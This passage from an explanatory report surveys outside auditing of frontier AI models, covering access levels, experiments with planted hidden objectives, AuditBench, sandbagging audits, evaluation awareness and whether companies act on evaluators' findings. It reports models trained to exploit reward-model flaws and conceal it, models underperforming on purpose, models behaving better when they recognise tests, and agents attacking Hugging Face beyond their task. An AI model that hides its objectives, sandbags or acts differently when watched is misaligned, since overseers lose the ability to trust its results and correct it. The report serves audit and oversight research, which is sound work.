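Security risks grow with each level of access. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and someone with access to its internal values may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who study the filters learn how to get past them, which would help an attacker who stole their notes. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

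Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. The model would stay on the company's servers, and evaluators would run their tools through a controlled interface. Their accounts would expire automatically, give them access only to what they need, and log every file they open. They would read the most sensitive documents on site. Casper and colleagues add that auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, and the company would then run those tests on the real one. The secure enclave that AVERI tried with Google DeepMind is another way to protect each side's confidential information.

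Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. They may be right, but auditors add to the risk from employees, and the theft of METR's access key shows that attackers are interested in evaluators.

The demand on staff time is harder to avoid, because someone has to build the interface, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions while colleagues are trying to finish the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms to shorten negotiations, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies but call AL3 experimental, because in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They judge that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, but don't estimate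 how likely a leak is or how many hours the work would take.

### The model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden objective to test whether auditors could detect it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how four teams tried to discover the objective without knowing what it was.

The objective was to exploit flaws in the model's training. Companies often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or quote a country's population. They then trained it to exploit these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. One invented quirk was that reward models gave extremely low scores to any answer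 that admitted such flaws, so concealment was part of the objective.

Three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included testing behaviour, examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

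This is good evidence for the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues ask for, but only one team lacked the data, so its failure may partly be due to a lack of skill or bad luck. The data also contained documents that plainly described the quirks, and a company's real training data would seldom explain a model's fault so clearly.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that anyone can study. They tried two indirect ways of getting it to reveal its quirks. One asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, and the other asks it to complete a description of a strangely behaved assistant. In the original experiment, these methods revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Both almost always failed on the new model once it had learned to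 conceal its objective.

The researchers then looked inside the model and found one pattern of activity that appeared when the model exploited a quirk, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places, and when it read the invented documents. This suggests that the model had linked the separate habits. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. An auditor who came across the pattern might not have understood it, because in the model's original version it had mostly responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers are unsure whether the pattern would have helped an auditor.

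### What AuditBench found

A single model with a single secret is a narrow test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

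In each run, an AI auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model for a limited time and then offered ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
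| Chat, plus a helper that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus internal changes meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference to the success rate for models trained on conversations with the same weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

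White-box tools failed partly because the agent used them badly. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool identified features connected with competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. The changes meant to make models more honest also led some to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. A more capable agent, or a human expert, might have learned more from the same evidence.

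In one case, white-box access clearly helped, though no more than the best black-box tools did. With chat alone, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. It detected the bias in eight runs with a tool that picks out the concepts active inside the model, and in 14 with another that describes the model's internal activity in words. With each of two black-box tools, it did so in 15.

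AuditBench therefore gives little support to the idea that examining a model's internals is the best way to audit it, but it does not show that ordinary access is enough. The black-box helpers let the agent do things that a normal chat window doesn't allow, such as choosing the first words of a reply. An evaluator would need the company's permission to do this, and one limited to the public product might do no better than the agent with chat alone.

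### What retraining can reveal

Letting auditors retrain a model has shown more promise, although it also produces false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team had to work out which. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly when they could examine the models' internals, and two once they could retrain the models.

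The internal checks worked better than black-box methods, but they also raised suspicions about honest models. Retraining on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to tell them apart. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of retraining to remove any possible sandbagging. The study had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so its scores are not reliable estimates of how often auditors would succeed.

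*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports better results with another kind of retraining, which changes only a limited part of the model. It worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 and kept those that showed the hidden behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and much more often than an unmodified model. This selection made the test cleaner but also easier, because an auditor is most likely to miss a behaviour that rarely appears.

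A weakness of all these experiments is that somebody planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a flaw into a model changes a small and recognisable part of it, so the flaw may be easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that planned to underperform might reveal the plan in its chain of thought.

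### When a model recognises the test

The strongest argument for looking inside a model is that it may behave well only because it recognises a test. This evaluation awareness could hide most of a model's failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of the runs it takes to be real, and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognised no tests, 1,000 test runs would produce about 20 failures. If it recognised 80% of them, only 200 runs could produce a failure, and the evaluator would see about four.

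The evaluator would report a failure rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true one. Running more tests would only give the same wrong figure more precisely. To correct it, the evaluator would need to know which 200 runs the model had taken for real. Four failures in those 200 runs give the correct rate of 2%, although with so few failures, anything from about 0.5% to 5% would be plausible.

An evaluator can look in the chain of thought for signs that a model recognises a test, but the model may recognise it without writing that down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found unwritten signs of test awareness inside the model at a rate of 6.5%, and written signs at a rate of 0.8%. A newer method, which translates internal activity into words, found signs 16% of the time when the model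 had written none.

These rates are much lower than the 80% in the example. If the invented model recognised 6.5% of its tests, the evaluator would still see about 19 of the 20 failures. If it recognised 16%, the evaluator would see about 17. The distortion would be much worse if the model mostly recognised the tests that mattered, such as those offering it a chance to escape its controls, or if later models recognised more tests.

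Experiments also provide direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. All of these experiments required more access than sending prompts and reading answers.

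Apollo concludes that evaluators should at least receive the raw chain of thought, permission to retrain the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to see the model's internal activity and suppress its awareness of tests whenever the company's own staff can. More generally, Apollo says outsiders should have access equivalent to what the company used for its own evaluation, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule is reasonable because the company has already built the tools, but it would not help with kinds of access the company hasn't used in its own evaluations.

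Apollo also argues that training can more easily remove signs of bad intentions from a model's answers than from its internal activity. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt this, since white-box tools stopped helping on models trained more strongly not to confess. But the agent using the tools may have failed to find evidence that was there, so the question remains open.

A model can also respond to clues about who is asking. Transluce's August 2026 study, *user awareness in frontier models*, tested this with details that programming assistants such as Claude Code routinely keep about their users. The researchers gave the model either the user's email address alone or the address and a memory file with the user's name and professional background. Krywko's article on independent auditors described the effects as small on average.

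If the effects are that small, they are unlikely to overturn a test result. Evaluators could also try to avoid them by using accounts that look like an ordinary customer's, which doesn't require white-box access. This may be harder for an embedded evaluator, because a company account can easily reveal that its user works on safety.

### Which kinds of access have proved useful

In real audits, the evidence that deeper access finds more is clearest for documents and records. METR learned from Anthropic's private risk report that the company thought its research might already have more than doubled in speed, which no test of a model could have revealed. At OpenAI, chains of thought showed that the agents had identified the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. Sharing documents and records also exposes less of a model's design than sharing its internal values would, though documents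 can contain trade secrets.

The evidence on retraining models and looking inside them comes mainly from experiments with planted flaws and from developers' own research. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows that a model's internals can reveal something its words do not, but Anthropic found this itself. Outsiders with the same tools might plausibly catch what the company had missed or chosen not to pursue, but none of these experiments tested that.

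A company could test fairly cheaply whether deeper access reveals more faults by giving two outside teams the same frontier model, the same documents and the same number of weeks, but letting only one team examine the model's internals. If that team found no more than the other, the company would have a good argument for keeping the internals closed. A single trial would not be conclusive, since the model might have no serious hidden fault to find, but it would compare the two kinds of access on a model that companies use.

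## Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Deeper access does little for safety if a company ignores what evaluators find with it. The broadest evidence on whether companies act on findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, from Harvard's Belfer Center research centre. They looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had responded to outsiders' findings about frontier models. For most of the serious findings, they saw no adequate response from the company.

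### How the Belfer study counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They divided the reports into distinct findings and then narrowed the list.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard under companies' own safety frameworks | 211 |
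| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies can hardly dismiss a hazard as irrelevant when their own safety frameworks list it. But a study based on those frameworks will tend to leave out harms they barely cover, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

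A company counted as responding only if it made a specific change (such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access), documented the change publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a disguised request gets dangerous laboratory instructions out of a model, and the company installs a filter against that disguise. The filter counts as a response only if the company announces it and credits the evaluator, although it protects the public equally well either way.

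By this definition, companies had not responded adequately to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86.0%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

Some political effects of outside evaluation came too late to be included. According to a November NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development has worried people in the field, some of whom are calling for new regulation. California sued OpenAI the same month, and its attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's account of the lawsuit does not link it to any evaluator's finding, so the lawsuit might not have been included anyway.

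### Responses the public cannot see

There are good reasons to doubt that companies document nearly everything they fix. If they don't, the study does not show that they ignored 86% of significant findings.

A company may repair a fault without announcing it. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A company that fixes vulnerabilities like these may not want to describe the repairs, because doing so could help an attacker. A routine update may also remove a fault that nobody was trying to fix.

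Undisclosed fixes could change the result substantially. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of the total. If they had fixed nine in ten, about 9% would remain. Public documents cannot show which is closer to the truth.

Confidentiality can also hide whether an evaluator's finding led to a repair. Under the contract terms that OpenAI has published, an evaluator may know that the company fixed a fault but need written permission to say so. Companies could credit outside evaluators in system cards, but the cards contain fairly little outside work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

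The Belfer researchers allow for both of these explanations. They limit their conclusion to "available information" and to responses that outsiders can attribute and verify. The study is therefore strong evidence that companies seldom say publicly what they do with findings, but much weaker evidence about how often they fix the faults. Failing to disclose is a problem in itself, because a customer or regulator cannot rely on a repair they don't know about.

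The study's abstract gives no rule for old or disputed findings. The oldest reports date from the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and a company has no reason to repair a model it has withdrawn unless the successor has the same fault. A finding may also be wrong. METR, for example, had to halve its first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon. Showing that a test was faulty is a reasonable answer, but it would not meet the study's definition of a response because the company has not changed its model.

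The classification also depends on judgement, particularly about what is "proportionate". After the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version. Researchers could disagree about whether those updates were proportionate. Casper also led the 2024 paper that called for deeper access for auditors, so he is not a neutral observer. Still, misjudgements would have to be very common to change the overall result. If the researchers had wrongly rejected 40 responses, 114 of the 179 findings (64%) would still lack a qualifying response.

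Errors can run in the other direction too, since a documented response may not work, as AISI's repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 suggest.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's response to outside advice on its gpt-oss model is documented in unusual detail. Before the model's release in August 2025, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the experiments in which OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses. OpenAI gave them a draft paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

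METR (2025) describes a deliberately narrow task. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that would improve its elicitation or add useful tests. It did not ask whether releasing the model was wise. METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
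| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR had marked six of the 17 as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of these and partly addressed the sixth.

The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore determine whether OpenAI rated it High, the level in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was robust and to train the model on similar material.

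OpenAI did both. It reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overstated their performance, and it added training examples in which o3 had planted errors in biological procedures. According to the model card, OpenAI also wrote a new test based on 52 procedures that are not available online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. The retrained gpt-oss scored below the expert baselines on both tests. These changes made it more credible that the model was below High.

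Across all the reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It published its reasons for rejecting three, all of which the reviewers had marked as urgent:

- **Let the model make several attempts at each task and keep the best, in every test.** OpenAI had done this in some experiments and expected little benefit from rerunning the rest.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal no other test provided, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
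- **Compare gpt-oss with closed models in a way that counts the closed models' refusals as zero.** This might have shown how much the open model would add where closed ones refuse to help. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used, so the comparison would reveal little.

The reason for keeping ProtocolQA is convincing, since an imperfect warning is better than none. OpenAI's reason for rejecting a method of finding higher scores is weaker. The company predicted that the scores would not rise much, but it was trying to estimate the worst case.

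OpenAI later wrote that it had provided its reasons for not adopting some recommendations, but the model card includes reasons for only three of the eleven it did not adopt. The published counts also disagree. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's recommendations, while METR counted eight. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, so the other reviewers made five. But OpenAI counted 12 urgent recommendations and METR marked only six of its own as urgent, which would mean the other reviewers made six urgent ones. The two organisations must have grouped or labelled some items differently.

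OpenAI and METR disagreed about whether OpenAI had met METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI lists the request as implemented because it edited the paper and kept ProtocolQA as a required test. METR regards it as only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published the scores that would earn a model that rating. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders still could not check the rating against a fixed standard.

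METR originally described this follow-up by comparing the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI treats the content of drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR complied and disclosed the edit, so readers know that the comparison existed but not what it showed.

The Belfer definition would probably exclude all of this influence, because OpenAI changed its tests and reporting rather than the model, its safeguards or access to it. Published accounts of how companies responded also seem to be uncommon. METR's website lists ten reviews and tests of companies' models or systems from October 2025 to early November 2026, and only the description of the gpt-oss review mentions what the company did next. However, METR has also reported on changes Anthropic planned to make to a risk report.

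### Findings and release decisions

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI's paper on the retraining experiments, states that the results contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss. The reviewers therefore improved the evidence for a release that went ahead. OpenAI has said more generally that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples are of better tests and additional evidence, and none is of a delayed launch.

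Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at AVERI, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a company decides whether to release a model. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 followed this cycle except for the final round of testing.

The clearest case of a test result stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of its own tests. Gabriel Alfour wrote in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that he knew of no model that outside tests had blocked or delayed. His claim is hard to check from public documents, because a company that postponed a launch after a confidential warning might announce a later date without giving the reason. But a company that wanted credit for listening to evaluators would have a reason to publicise such a delay.

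### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms modelled on these industries could make companies respond to findings more consistently. The mechanisms they list cover access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. In practice, a company would have to answer a finding by a deadline and repair the fault, someone else would check the repair, and an inspector would return later to see whether it had lasted.

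The PCAOB has powers of this kind over the firms that audit American public companies. Under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. If the inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the firm has 12 months to fix the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction. The criticism stays private during that time, and a sample PCAOB inspection report places it in a non-public appendix. If the firm misses the deadline, the PCAOB can publish the criticism.

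An audit firm therefore has to fix the problems to keep them confidential. OpenAI's contracts protect confidential findings whether or not the company fixes anything. An AI evaluator could adopt the PCAOB's approach by keeping the details of a jailbreak secret while the company worked on a fix, then testing the fix and publicly reporting that the weakness remained if it failed. The period would have to be much shorter than 12 months, because companies release major models every few months.

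These duties do not guarantee safety, and comparing oversight structures cannot show how many more faults AI companies would repair if they had similar duties. Researchers would need repair rates from industries with and without a duty to respond to estimate that.

### A public register of findings

A public register would list each finding and the company's response. California already has something similar for public bodies. The California State Auditor's *Cannabis Business Licensing* page, which covers an audit of a grant programme for local governments, lists every recommendation with a link to the latest response. Audited bodies must report progress 60 days, six months and one year after an audit. If they have not carried out a recommendation after a year, they must explain why to the auditor and the legislature, or state when they intend to do it.

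American federal agencies also respond publicly to their auditors. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) audited the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reviewing the filings of more than 7,400 companies. According to its report, managers agreed with all three recommendations and set out corrective actions with estimated dates.

A register for AI could work in four steps:

1. The evaluator files the finding, with the date, the version of the model and an estimate of how serious it is.
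2. The company replies by a deadline that it has repaired the fault, rejects the finding, or considers it out of date, and gives its reasons.
3. The evaluator checks any repair and records the result.
4. Both sides update the entry after a fixed period, or when a new model comes out.

Two cases from 2025 and 2026 might have looked like this:

| Finding | Company's response | Evaluator's check | Status |
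|---|---|---|---|
| METR: OpenAI has no clear public criteria for rating a model High | Implemented, through edits to the paper | Partly addressed, because the thresholds are still private | Disputed |
| AISI: a universal jailbreak defeats GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards | Several updates to the safeguards | Not possible, because the version supplied had a configuration problem | Open |

The entry for GPT-5.5 discloses that a jailbreak exists, as OpenAI's own system card did, without explaining how to perform it. If disclosing even that were too risky before the jailbreak was fixed, the register could withhold the entry for a short, fixed time. The GPT-5.5 case also shows why California's first deadline of 60 days would be too slow for a test done shortly before release. For a serious finding, the company would need to reply before launch, while it could still change the launch decision.

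With such a register, researchers repeating the Belfer study would no longer have to search company documents for signs of a response. They could tell faults that a company had quietly fixed from those it had not fixed, and see which findings it disputed and why. They would still have to judge whether a response was proportionate, but they could start from the views of both the evaluator and the company.

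A register would not show whether a repair will withstand the next attack. It would also omit any finding that an evaluator withheld for fear of losing access. And if companies are judged by how many faults remain open, they might concentrate on those that are easy to mark as repaired.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), which examined public statements by the world's largest companies, recommends that companies state which safeguards address which risks. Companies could start doing this on their own, but the study's findings suggest that they should not choose the list of risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. In a register, evaluators would choose the entries, and if a company did not reply, the register would show a dated blank response beside the finding.
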